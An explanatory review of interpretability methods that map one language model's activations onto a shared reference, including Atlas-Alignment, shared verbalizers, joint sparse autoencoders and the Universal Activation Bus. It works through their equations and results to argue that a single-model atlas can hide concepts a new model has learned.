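The borrowed directions kept about 85% of the effect on average. This is probably the best evidence for a single atlas, because it measures what a user would lose by not working in the subject model directly. The loss is modest, though it is more than a quarter at layer 19.

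The scoring was generous in some respects. It used whichever of ten steering strengths worked best, and the judge looked only for the topic, so nonsense that mentioned gardening could still count. In one sample, steering Llama towards Reddit comments made it repeat that it was not sure it understood the joke. All ten topics are also everyday ones that would have appeared thousands of times in any language model's training data. The experiment shows that common concepts carry over well enough to change behaviour, but it did not test rare or new ones.

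### One reader for several models

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) extends the idea of a shared reference to verbalizers, which are language models that take in another model's activation and answer questions about it in sentences. It uses a single verbalizer, usually the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, for activations from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families. A small trained network called an adapter converts each activation into a form the verbalizer can process as if it were a series of words. The verbalizer then answers questions, such as what a person's profession was, without seeing the text that produced the activation.

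In the first stage of training, the adapter learns to help the reader reconstruct the original text from an activation. In the second, the adapter and some added parameters in the reader learn together from about 950,000 questions and answers. For a new model, the researchers can freeze the reader and train only a new adapter. They scored answers by how closely they matched a reference answer in meaning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.379 when reading its own activations. Qwen3-4B scored 0.369 on the same activations after full training, and 0.346 with a frozen reader and a new adapter. LatentQA, a separate method that trains Llama to read itself, scored 0.370. So a reader from a different family does nearly as well on this test as the model itself.

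It also saves less computation than an atlas does. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the 4-billion-parameter reader cut one pass through the question-and-answer data from 26.5 to 11.6 processor-hours. Every new model and layer still needs its own adapter.

A control experiment in the same paper suggests a weakness of shared readers. The researchers removed the activation, so the trained reader had to answer from the question alone. It still did much better than an untrained reader on questions about topic, tone and the like, though it remained weak on specific facts. Some of its skill therefore comes from having learned what answers are usually like. Given an unfamiliar concept, a reader might produce a plausible guess, and its fluent answer would give no sign of this. The test questions cover ordinary short texts such as news items, film reviews and Wikipedia entries, so they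 do not show how often such guessing happens.

Meng and colleagues share less between models. Each subject model keeps its own dictionary, and the shared reader only writes the labels. They trained the reader, Gemma 3 27B, on 48,000 features that already had good labels. During training, they added a feature's direction to the reader's internal activations, and the reader learned to produce the label. To read a smaller model, they used ordinary text to fit a map A(x) = Wx + b from its activations to the reader's. A feature with direction d then becomes Wd, because adding d to any activation changes the map's output by Wd.

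For each model, they tested this on 1,000 features with especially clear labels and counted how often the new label matched the existing one. The large model's labels for its own features matched 56% of the time. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, labels from the borrowed large reader matched 17.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for a reader trained on the small model itself. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the borrowed reader did worse, at 32.1% compared with 39.4% for the model's own. Borrowing seems to help when the subject model is too weak to describe its own features and to hurt when it isn't. All three models belong to one family and split text into the same tokens, which makes the mapping easier than it would be between models from different companies.

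This arrangement deals with the most resource-intensive step, labelling, and avoids one source of reference bias. The dictionary comes from the subject model, so a feature for a concept that the reader lacks still gets an entry, whereas with Atlas-Alignment the concept would have none. The label may be wrong, but someone can find the feature and look at the passages that activate it.

All of this work used models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. The atlas came from a model with about 2 billion parameters, and its largest subject models had 8 billion. The largest model described by any of the shared readers, Yi-1.5-34B, had 34 billion. GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020, and today's leading models are very likely much larger, although the companies behind them generally do not publish their sizes. If Huh and colleagues are right, big models should resemble each other more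 than small ones do, which favours an atlas made from a very capable model. But they also expect that two models can align only as far as the one that captures less information allows. In almost any pairing with a new frontier model, a 2-billion-parameter atlas model would capture less.

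## The case that one atlas hides what is new

If a new model has concepts that the atlas lacks, someone who reads it through the atlas might never find out. The argument for this has three steps:

1. A search that starts from the atlas's labels never asks about a concept that is not on the list.
2. Researchers fit the alignment map to activity that both models share, on texts they chose in advance. A concept that only one model has, or that rarely comes up in those texts, has little influence on the map.
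3. Some maps cannot answer "none of these". They describe every part of the subject model in atlas terms, even if nothing in the atlas matches.

If all three hold, a search will not find a concept missing from the atlas, and anyone who finds it another way will see a familiar label on it. Nobody has tested the whole argument, but the published methods are detailed enough to check each step.

### Searching with a fixed list

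This worry predates atlases. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues labeled the units of image-recognition networks from a list of 1,197 visual concepts. A unit is roughly a neuron that produces a map of where in the picture it is active. They used photographs in which most of the concepts were already outlined. For each unit, they marked the regions where it was most active and compared them with the outlines for every concept. The score was the area where the two overlapped, divided by the total area they covered together. Each unit got the label of its best-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share eight pixels.

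Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit would score badly if its concept was not on the list. In one check, they took units that people had already been able to describe and asked raters whether the method's labels fitted the images. In the highest layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% and 82% respectively. Low layers respond mostly to colours and textures, and the list had 584 objects but only 11 colours and 47 textures. Other errors probably contributed to the gap, but it was more than twice as wide in the lowest layer, where the list had fewer relevant concepts.

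A list can also include many concepts that no unit matches while leaving out others that units respond to. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only about a quarter of the listed concepts matched any unit, even in the network that did best. A label that only roughly fits a unit can also mislead. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe a unit that Network Dissection labeled "bullring" but that responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

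In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) call this limitation the closed-world assumption. They replace the human outlines with a model that can outline whatever a user names, and their explanations fit the neurons about as well as before. The user still has to supply the names, so the method helps with concepts that nobody had outlined but not with ones that nobody has thought of.

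For language models, the usual alternative to fixed labels is to have another model write descriptions in its own words. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys this work and gives the same reason for it, that a fixed set of concepts may miss what a model has learned for itself. The descriptions are often poor. In the 2023 study that started this line of work, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for predicting the neuron's activity.

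SAEs also avoid a fixed list, because the labels come after the features. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are most useful when concepts are the outputs of a task rather than inputs known beforehand. Puri and colleagues likewise criticise older methods for depending on a predefined choice of concepts. But Atlas-Alignment uses what an SAE found in Gemma as the input to a search of Llama, so the atlas is again a fixed list when applied to Llama.

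Their method allows two ways around this. First, a researcher can build a query from passages about a topic instead of from labels, as in the retrieval test. Someone interested in chess fortresses could do this without a fortress label, but would have to think of fortresses first. Second, a researcher can start from Llama's neurons and read the alignment map T row by row. This covers every neuron, including any that respond to something new, but it still describes them in the atlas's terms, so what it reveals depends on how the map was made.

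### Texts chosen in advance

Puri and colleagues took their passages from the Pile, a text collection published in 2020, so the passages cannot cover events after that year. The researchers split the texts into sentences, dropped the shortest and longest 5%, and removed duplicates and sentences made up only of numbers or symbols. The remaining passages average 120 characters, and none is longer than 391, so they are too short for a concept that depends on a long context, such as an argument that runs through a whole document.

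A concept that does appear in the passages may still be too rare to affect the map much. Before fitting the best-performing map, Puri and colleagues scale each passage's values to the same overall size, so all passages count about equally. If a concept appears in 50 of the half million passages, it makes up 0.01% of the data, and getting it wrong barely increases the map's overall error.

Suppose the passages do include some about fortresses, and Llama has a neuron for them but the atlas has no such feature. The neuron will fire alongside the atlas features active in those passages, probably the ones for chess, so the map will tend to link it to chess. That link is correct, but it leaves out what distinguishes the neuron from other chess neurons.

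The choice of texts can change the conclusions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Ramaswamy and others in which different sets of examples led to inconsistent findings about a model's concepts. Puri and colleagues' tests cannot show how much this matters for their map, because nearly all their test passages came from the same collection as the ones they used for fitting.

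An SAE trained on Llama itself would also depend on its training texts. But it would usually be trained on far more text than an alignment map is, so a rare concept would have many more chances to influence the features the SAE learns.

### A map that cannot answer "none of these"

The third step is an inference from the published equations for orthogonal Procrustes, the best-performing map. Puri and colleagues do not discuss it. The inference is simplest when the subject model has as many neurons as the atlas has features, which makes T a square matrix.

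The method minimizes ‖S − CTᵀ‖² subject to TTᵀ = I, where S is the subject model's table and C is the atlas's. Multiplying out the square gives:

‖S − CTᵀ‖² = ‖S‖² + ‖CTᵀ‖² − 2 tr(MTᵀ), where M = SᵀC

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. M has one entry for each pair of a neuron and a feature, and the entry is large if both are strongly active on the same passages. The term ‖S‖² does not depend on T. Neither does ‖CTᵀ‖², because a square T only rotates or reflects the atlas's values, which leaves their overall size unchanged. The best T therefore maximizes tr(MTᵀ).

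To find it, split M into three parts with a standard technique, the singular value decomposition:

M = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are directions in the subject model, and the columns of V are directions in the atlas. The decomposition pairs them off. Σ is a diagonal matrix whose entries σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on, none of them negative, record how strongly the two directions in each pair are active together. Substituting this into the trace gives:

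tr(MTᵀ) = tr(ΣZ) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + σ₃z₃₃ + …, where Z = VᵀTᵀU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which makes Z the identity matrix. Solving for T gives:

T = UVᵀ

Σ has dropped out. The map keeps the pairing of directions and discards the record of how strongly each pair is shared.

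Take a case with three neurons and three features:

M = diag(100, 80, 1)

Neuron 1 and feature 1 are strongly active together, and so are neuron 2 and feature 2, but neuron 3 and feature 3 hardly are. U and V are both the identity matrix, so T is too. The map therefore matches neuron 3 with feature 3 at a weight of 1, the same weight it gives neuron 1 and feature 1. The result would be the same if the last entry of M were 0.001. Even if that entry were zero, neuron 3 would still be paired with feature 3, the only one left, although the sign of the match would be arbitrary.

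In the actual experiments, T is not square, because the Llama layer in the retrieval test has about 14,000 neurons and the smaller atlas has about 16,000 features. This makes ‖CTᵀ‖² depend on T, and UVᵀ is no longer guaranteed to be the best solution. About 2,000 directions in the atlas have no counterpart in Llama, so a query along one of them would get no match. But the condition TTᵀ = I still gives every neuron a row of length one, which means every neuron gets a full-length description.

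Later stages of the method also remove information about strength. Puri and colleagues rescale each row of T to length one before comparing T with a query, whichever method produced it. A map based on simple covariance would keep the example's 100, 80 and 1, but this rescaling would turn them all into 1. Their confidence measure, on which orthogonal Procrustes averaged 0.92, standardises the similarity scores and then converts them into probabilities that add up to one. The confidence would therefore be the same if all the similarities were a hundred times smaller.

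Real rows are less tidy than those in the example, which makes a missing counterpart easier to notice. If a neuron has no counterpart, its row may be spread thinly over many features. If the row were spread evenly over 16,384 features, each weight would be 1/128, or about 0.008, and a reader who saw such a low best match could reasonably conclude that nothing fitted. The method has no cutoff for low matches, whereas Network Dissection left a unit unlabeled if its best score was too low.

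A defender of the atlas can also reply that nobody has to throw Σ away. The computer works it out along with U and V, so researchers could report it beside each match. In the example, the 1 next to the third pair would warn the reader not to rely on it. The raw number needs some care, because σ is small when two directions have little to do with each other, but also when they match perfectly and are rarely active. Dividing by the overall size of each direction's activity separates the two cases:

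σᵢ / (‖Suᵢ‖ · ‖Cvᵢ‖)

The result always lies between 0 and 1. If neuron 3 and feature 3 each have an overall size of 10, it is 1/100, and they have almost nothing in common. If each has an overall size of 1, the result is 1, and the full weight in T was correct. So the third step holds for the square version of the method and largely for the version in use, but it is the easiest of the three to repair.

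### Old words for new concepts

Even a reader who knows that a match is weak needs words for what the neuron responds to. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that existing words encourage people to see their own concepts in a model. Their example is a neuron that OpenAI reported in 2017, which tracks fairly well whether a text is positive or negative. Once people call it the "sentiment neuron", they tend to assume that it represents what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that the two may differ. With a borrowed atlas, people can read their own concepts into a model twice, first when someone puts an English label on a Gemma feature and again when the map attaches that label to a Llama neuron.

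Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, which they illustrate but do not try to prove. One objection is that the difference will shrink as models improve. They reply that it will probably grow once machines outperform people. Their example is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and may have come from a pattern no human had thought of.

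Another objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words can convey any concept. The paper largely accepts this but responds that long descriptions are cumbersome. Without the word "house", for instance, nobody could form "houseboat" or "courthouse". The disagreement is therefore narrower than its title suggests. But the labels in an atlas are short, so even someone who raises this objection has reason to doubt them.

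Hewitt and colleagues later measured how much a short label can lose. They scored their trained words for seven styles of answer on a scale where 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples. The trained words averaged 92%. When the researchers replaced each one with a long description that the model had written, the average was 83%. With the first synonym the model suggested, it was 25%, and with the best synonym, 39%.

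Some of the synonyms would make baffling labels. Asking the small model Gemma 3 4B for a "lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened replies from Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment shows that one word often conveys much less than a paragraph, but it does not test concepts that people lack, because all seven styles have ordinary English names.

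### New concepts as combinations of old ones

The best reply to the whole argument is that an atlas can combine familiar ideas, as long descriptions do. A new concept doesn't need its own entry if the atlas contains its parts, as it may for the chess fortress.

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes gives some evidence for this. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) found that features in a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. But other features from the large dictionary improved the small one when added to it, so they carried information it had lacked.

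A combination of atlas directions is informative only if it uses few directions and a person can recognise what it describes. Activations in the atlas model have about 2,300 entries, far fewer than the atlas has directions, so without a limit on the number of directions, some combination will reproduce almost any activation, even random noise.

Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection to describe each neuron in an image network with a short formula that joins listed concepts by "and", "or" and "not". The average overlap score rose from 0.059 with one concept per neuron to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. They suggest that some of the unexplained activity may come from concepts missing from the list, though it could also be noise.

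They then inspected 128 neurons and judged that 88 had learned something coherent. For 28 of these, the concepts in the formula had no obvious connection. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The neuron responds to vertical rails, which all three tend to have. The formula did pick out a concept that was not on the list, but hardly anyone could have identified it without looking at the pictures.

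Chess provides a harder case. AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched it for concepts without using any labels. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction v that was more active at every step of the chosen line:

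minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at step t of the chosen line and the worse line, and minimizing ‖v‖₁ keeps v simple. (The inequality reverses if the plan is to avoid something.) Most of the resulting candidates failed a test of whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn them.

Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each remaining concept from directions typical of human games, and then from directions typical of AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error, and about 73% passed. This suggests that directions from human games, even in combination, often don't fully capture these concepts. It is not strong evidence, because the candidate concepts came from AlphaZero's games and the test does not show how large the errors were.

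Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts. At first they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying its solutions to those, they found it in 24 of 51 new ones. The sample is small, and some of the gain may come from learning to look for odd moves.

The concepts were mostly made of familiar parts. In one puzzle, White provokes a weakness near Black's king and later gives up the queen for a lasting advantage. Any strong player knows both techniques, but a grandmaster missed the idea because it goes against the usual principles. Schut and colleagues say that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. A weighted list of atlas features could include the parts, but it would not show how they fit together. The grandmasters learned the concepts from the positions and AlphaZero's moves, without being shown any labels.

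## The case for a reference built from several models

A reference made from one model can contain only what that model represents. One remedy is to build the reference from several models, so that no single model defines the coordinates for the rest. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), for example, rotates five language models from four organisations into one space, with "no model privileged". One set of labels and tools could work for all the models, and a concept that one model lacks could still be included if another represents it.

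Some researchers build a reference from several models by training one feature dictionary on them, while others rotate the models onto a common average. The Universal Activation Bus, a system from August 2026, combines parts of both approaches.

### One code that rebuilds every model

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a joint dictionary of 6,144 features on three image models. DINOv2 was trained on unlabeled images, SigLIP on image-text pairs, and ViT on images labeled by category. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same features.

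At each training step, the procedure picks one model i at random and encodes its activations Aᵢ for a batch of pictures:

Z = TopK(Wᵢ(Aᵢ − bᵢ))

Here Wᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder's trained weights, and TopK keeps the K largest feature strengths and sets the others to zero. All three decoders D then rebuild their own model's activations from this one code, and the loss adds up their errors:

L = ‖A₁ − ZD₁‖ + ‖A₂ − ZD₂‖ + ‖A₃ − ZD₃‖

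Suppose a feature fires on dog faces when the code comes from DINOv2. ViT's decoder can use that feature well only if it maps the feature to ViT's own direction for dog faces. The loss therefore aligns the features during training, so nobody has to match them afterwards.

To see how many features the models really share, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each one fired in each model, turned the counts into shares p₁, p₂ and p₃, and calculated an entropy:

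FE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

A feature scores 1 if it fires equally often in all three models, log 2 / log 3 (about 0.63) if it fires equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 features scored at the top of the scale, a second cluster scored near 0.6, and few scored below 0.2.

The entropy compares only totals, so a feature can score 1 even if it fires on different pictures in each model. A stricter measure is how often a feature that fires in one model also fires in the other two on the same input. That happened for about 27% of firings in DINOv2, 33% in ViT and 34% in SigLIP.

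Some features fired only in DINOv2. They responded to lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, and the corners of box-shaped objects. This fits DINOv2's training, which rewards consistent descriptions of different crops of the same scene. A joint dictionary can therefore contain a concept specific to one model and show which one.

A reference built from several models still favours what they have in common. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that concepts present in all the models reduce the total error most, so joint training selects for them, whereas training an SAE on one model does not. When they compared the joint dictionary with separately trained ones, only 23% of its features for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT had a close match. They suggest that joint training discovers shared concepts that separate training misses. That may be true of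 some features, but two SAEs trained on the same model also differ a good deal, and the only baseline in this comparison was random directions.

They also report that more widely shared features tend to be more important, with a correlation of 0.63 overall and 0.89 among features that often fire together. Part of this correlation comes from how the measures are defined. Importance means a feature's average contribution to the rebuilt activations, so a feature that fires often will tend to score high on both importance and sharing. A rare concept that only one model has would therefore count as unimportant, even if it mattered a lot to someone examining that model.

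### A shared choice of features

Nothing in this method forces two models to use the same features for the same picture. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, therefore make the choice jointly. Each model s computes a score hₛ for every feature, and the procedure adds up the scores before picking the winners:

I = TopK(h₁ + h₂ + h₃)

Every model then keeps only the features on the list I, each with its own strengths zₛ. The loss has two parts:

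L = Σ error(xₛ, Dₛzₛ) + λ Σ error(xₜ, Dₜzₛ)

The first sum covers each model's activations xₛ rebuilt from its own code. The second covers every pair of different models, with model t's activations rebuilt from model s's code, and λ sets the weight of this second sum.

They tested the method on DINOv2 and on the image and text halves of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. For each feature, they took the 50 examples that activated it most in each model, tallied the labels of the pictures, and measured how much the tallies overlapped across models. The average overlap was 0.80 out of 1. It fell to 0.26 when features were selected separately for each model, and Thasarathan's older method reached 0.22 on the same data. The comparison with Thasarathan's method may be unfair, because that method explained only 11% of the variation in DINOv2's activations here, although DINOv2 was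 the model it reconstructed best in its original paper.

Some of the high overlap also follows from the design, because models that have to use the same list of features will tend to activate them on the same pictures. Ognev and colleagues found this effect when they trained a SPARC dictionary on four language models. The models' feature strengths were more strongly correlated in SPARC than in their own SharedSAE when features were selected jointly, but less strongly when each model selected its own.

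The joint choice usually has a cost. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary and the number of active features, it made activations harder to rebuild from a model's own code, on average over the three models, although rebuilding one model from another improved by about two to three times as much. DINOv2 was an exception in the main comparison. Its own code explained 69% of the variation with the joint choice and only 7% without it, while both halves of CLIP did worse. A more revealing result is in an appendix, where the researchers trained joint dictionaries on five image encoders, on five text encoders, and on all ten together. These are the shares of variation that each encoder's own code explained:

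| Encoder | Input | Dictionary for five encoders of the same kind | Dictionary for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Pictures | 0.678 | 0.376 |
| ViT | Pictures | 0.651 | 0.492 |
| SigLIP, image half | Pictures | 0.653 | 0.511 |
| CLIP, image half | Pictures | 0.698 | 0.563 |
| Swin | Pictures | 0.580 | 0.445 |
| E5 | Text | 0.784 | 0.715 |
| GTE | Text | 0.800 | 0.734 |
| SigLIP, text half | Text | 0.743 | 0.704 |
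| Qwen | Text | 0.819 | 0.788 |
| CLIP, text half | Text | 0.813 | 0.786 |

All ten encoders lost something, which is expected when more models share a dictionary of the same size. But the five text encoders lost between 0.03 and 0.07, while the five image encoders lost between 0.13 and 0.30, probably because a caption contains less than the picture it describes. A dictionary shared by both kinds of encoder has little room for features that captions leave out, such as perspective lines. DINOv2, in which Thasarathan's team had found those lines, lost the most.

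The arithmetic of adding scores can also put a model at a disadvantage. If one model's scores are on a larger scale, they can decide the result by themselves. Ognev and colleagues therefore divide each model's feature strengths aₘ by their overall size before adding them:

I = TopK(a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖)

In half of the training steps, one model picked at random chooses the features alone. The resulting dictionary explained 96.6% as much variation as separate dictionaries for the four models. The difference from the SPARC dictionary was largest for Gemma 3, whose activations are on an extreme scale. When Gemma chose features alone, the new dictionary explained 82% of the variation, compared with 25% for the SPARC dictionary. A model can therefore fit a joint reference badly even if its concepts are not unusual.

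Dividing by size gives every model equal weight, but it does not protect a concept that only one model has. Suppose one place is left on the list. All four models give feature A a normalised strength of 0.2, for a total of 0.8. One model gives feature B a strength of 0.5 and the others give it nothing, so feature A is added. The steps that use only one model's strengths work against this, and each of the four models is used alone in about one step in eight. The 96.6% figure cannot show whether that is enough because, as Ognev and colleagues point out, an average over all tokens gives little weight to rare ones.

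### Rotating models onto a common average

The other approach is to find a common space for the models before looking at features. If researchers fit a separate map for each direction between every two models, ten models need 90 maps, and mapping from model A to C directly may give a different result from going through B. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) instead fits one map from each model into a shared space, so ten models need ten maps and there is a single route between any two.

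Let Xₘ be the table of model m's activations, with one row for each text or picture. The method, generalized Procrustes analysis, looks for rotations Ωₘ and a common table U that

minimize ‖X₁Ω₁ − U‖² + ‖X₂Ω₂ − U‖² + … + ‖X_MΩ_M − U‖²

The algorithm alternates between updating U and updating the rotations. With the rotations fixed, the best U is the average of the rotated tables. With U fixed, finding each model's rotation is a separate Procrustes problem of the kind that Atlas-Alignment solves for one atlas and one subject model. Once the algorithm converges, an activation x from model n maps to xΩₙΩₘᵀ in model m.

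Rotating a model into the shared space loses no information, because it leaves all the distances within the model unchanged, but averaging the models does. Suppose ten models share a chess direction, which the rotations line up, and only one has an equally strong direction for fortresses. If the other nine have nothing in that position, the average keeps the chess direction at full strength but the fortress direction at only a tenth of its strength, and so a hundredth of its variance. In practice, the rotations would probably match the fortress direction with something unrelated in the other models, which would blur it further.

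Achara and colleagues tested the shared space on transcripts of talks in ten languages, using a different language model for each language. The task was to find a sentence's translation among another model's activations. Separate maps for each pair of models succeeded 43.0% of the time and the shared space 43.3%, so the advantage of the shared space is convenience and consistency, not accuracy.

Adding a small network that moves each activation towards the average direction of all ten models for that sentence raised accuracy to 50.3%, and from 23.6% to 31.4% for the worst pair of languages. It also reduced the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the space from 518 to 321. Discarding differences between models helps to match translations, but it would probably make it harder to find what one model has and the others lack.

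The correction can also move activations towards a bad average. In one test, the shared space contained only two image models, and outline drawings had replaced half of the photographs used to align them. A classifier trained on one model's activations and applied to the other's was right 71.9% of the time with rotation alone and 64.3% with the correction.

### The Universal Activation Bus

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, use a shared space of this sort as a standard connection for interpretability tools, like a bus in computing, which is a common channel that different components plug into. They built the space from four language models (Llama 3.2, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3) with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters each.

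They ran about 119,000 documents through the models and recorded the activations halfway through each model's layers. Most of the documents were web pages, and the rest were instructions, code and math problems. Because the models split text into tokens differently, they used only the places where a token ends in all four models, which gave 1.4 million matched positions.

An activation h from model m reaches the shared space in three steps. A fixed normalisation Nₘ gives all the entries the same spread and reduces the correlations between them. A linear adapter Aₘ, which is specific to the model, converts the result into 3,072 numbers. Finally, a small network Φ, the same for every model, produces the shared state z. The decoder runs through similar steps in reverse, with its own adapter Bₘ and shared network Ψ:

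z = Eₘ(h) = Φ(AₘNₘ(h))

Dₘ(z) = Nₘ⁻¹(BₘΨ(z))

Training minimizes three errors together. The first comes from rebuilding a model's activation from its own state, and the second from rebuilding it from the other models' states. The third is large if different models' states for the same text are no closer together than their states for different texts.

Kim and colleagues then freeze everything. To connect a new model u, they calculate the average state of the four source models for each text,

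c(x) = ¼(z₁(x) + z₂(x) + z₃(x) + z₄(x))

and train only the two adapters of the new model, with the loss

L = (error in rebuilding u's own activation) + ‖zᵤ(x) − c(x)‖²

Existing labels and tools stay valid because everything they depend on stays the same. The main test case was OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI.

The models' states align very well. When one model's state for a text was compared with 3,600 states from another model, the nearest one belonged to the same text at least 99.6% of the time, even if one of the two models joined after the reference was frozen. On new kinds of text, in nine categories that each contained many similar items, the right text ranked first 61% to 79% of the time and in the top ten 80% to 91% of the time. For OLMo, using 10,000 matched positions gave nearly the same retrieval accuracy as using 100,000.

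Simple classifiers, or probes, carried over just as well. Kim and colleagues trained one for each of nine distinctions, such as toxic comments versus news texts, or positive versus negative film reviews. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes trained on all four source models together averaged 0.966, compared with 0.963 for probes trained separately for each model. The shared probes scored 0.959 on OLMo without retraining. Transfer was weakest for social bias, where they scored 0.853, compared with at least 0.956 on the source models. People chose and labeled all nine distinctions beforehand, so this is good evidence, but only about familiar concepts.

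Ten more models, with up to 14.8 billion parameters, were added to the space just as easily. But all ten came from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, which were also used to build it.

### What the shared tools missed

The results are worse for a shared feature dictionary. Kim and colleagues trained one SAE with 32,768 features on the four source models' activations and, for comparison, a separate SAE of the same size for each model. They replaced a model's activation with the version rebuilt from each dictionary and measured how much the model's next-token prediction loss rose, in nats. A rise of 0.1 nats means that the probability given to the correct next token falls by about 10% on average.

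| Model | Own dictionary | Shared dictionary | Activation set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.090 | 0.268 | 4.823 |
| Qwen3 | 0.061 | 0.349 | 6.794 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.078 | 0.284 | 6.579 |
| Falcon3 | 0.082 | 0.189 | 8.682 |
| OLMo | 0.128 | 0.398 | 4.485 |

The researchers describe this as keeping 94% to 99% of the usefulness of a model's own dictionary. To get these figures, they count the damage from setting the activation to zero as a complete loss, which makes almost any dictionary look good. In a direct comparison, the shared dictionary did two to six times as much damage as the model's own. For Qwen3, the probability of the correct token fell by about 30% with the shared dictionary, compared with 6% with the model's own.

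The gap comes mainly from the dictionary, since the shared space kept nearly all the information the models use for prediction. Mapping activations into the space and back, without the dictionary, changed the source models' loss by at most 0.01 nats and OLMo's by 0.043. Part of the gap may be due to limited capacity, because the shared dictionary covered four models with the same number of features that each of the other dictionaries had for one.

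This difference between space and dictionary matters for new concepts. Suppose a new model represents fortresses and none of the four source models does. The average c(x) then has no component for fortresses, so the second term of the loss penalizes the new model's encoder for including the concept, even though the first term rewards rebuilding the activation, which requires it. An encoder can satisfy both terms by representing the concept very faintly and having the model's own decoder amplify it. The round trip would then look almost perfect, but a dictionary trained on the source models would barely respond to the concept. This follows from the equations, and no experiment has tested it.

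A related failure occurred with sentiment. Kim and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. It was made for Qwen2.5, so they translated other models' activations into Qwen2.5's and left the autoencoder unchanged. A classifier then used only the descriptions to predict which of the nine categories the original text came from. It was right 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5, 88% to 94% for the source models, and 84.9% for OLMo.

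Nearly all of OLMo's shortfall came from the sentiment texts. The classifier recognised only three of the 50 (6%), compared with at least 86% of the texts in each of the other categories. Yet the shared probe separated positive from negative texts in OLMo with a score of 0.968. The sentiment information had therefore reached the shared space and was lost either in the translation to Qwen2.5 or in the wording of the descriptions. Someone who read only the descriptions would have had little reason to think that OLMo represented sentiment.

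In the last experiment, Kim and colleagues gave Llama an unfinished sentence about which AI model it was, translated the activation at the end of that sentence, and had Qwen's upper layers continue from there. The output was "I am Qwen, a large-scale language model developed by Alibaba Cloud". In the opposite direction, Llama's upper layers produced Llama's usual denial that it was an AI model, followed by a statement that it was a language model.

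Across all pairs of different models, the combined system predicted the same next token as the receiving model in 72% to 88% of cases. It agreed with the model that supplied the activation about as often as the two models already agreed with each other. This is less surprising given that the researchers replaced only the activation at the last position, so the receiving model had processed all the earlier words itself. Still, it suggests that when one model is used to interpret another's activation, some of the result reflects the interpreting model.

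### The models left out

These results apply only to models that passed a test beforehand. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each of nine candidates to Llama 3.2 and checked how often it found the right text among 4,096. They kept a model if the score was above 50%:

| Candidate | Correct text found first | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.6% | Kept |
| Falcon3 | 99.3% | Kept |
| OLMo 2 | 98.9% | Kept |
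| Qwen3 | 98.6% | Kept |
| Yi 1.5 | 4.7% | Rejected |
| Mistral | 2.6% | Rejected |
| Phi 3.5 | 1.7% | Rejected |
| Gemma 3 | 1.0% | Rejected |
| Apertus | 0.1% | Rejected |

The near-perfect retrieval is less surprising than it seems, because the screen had already selected models that succeeded at almost the same task. The space also depended on a single reference, since a model had to resemble Llama to be included. Kim and colleagues got the same split when they repeated the screen with Qwen in place of Llama, which rules out a quirk of Llama. But Qwen was not an independent reference, because it had passed the Llama screen.

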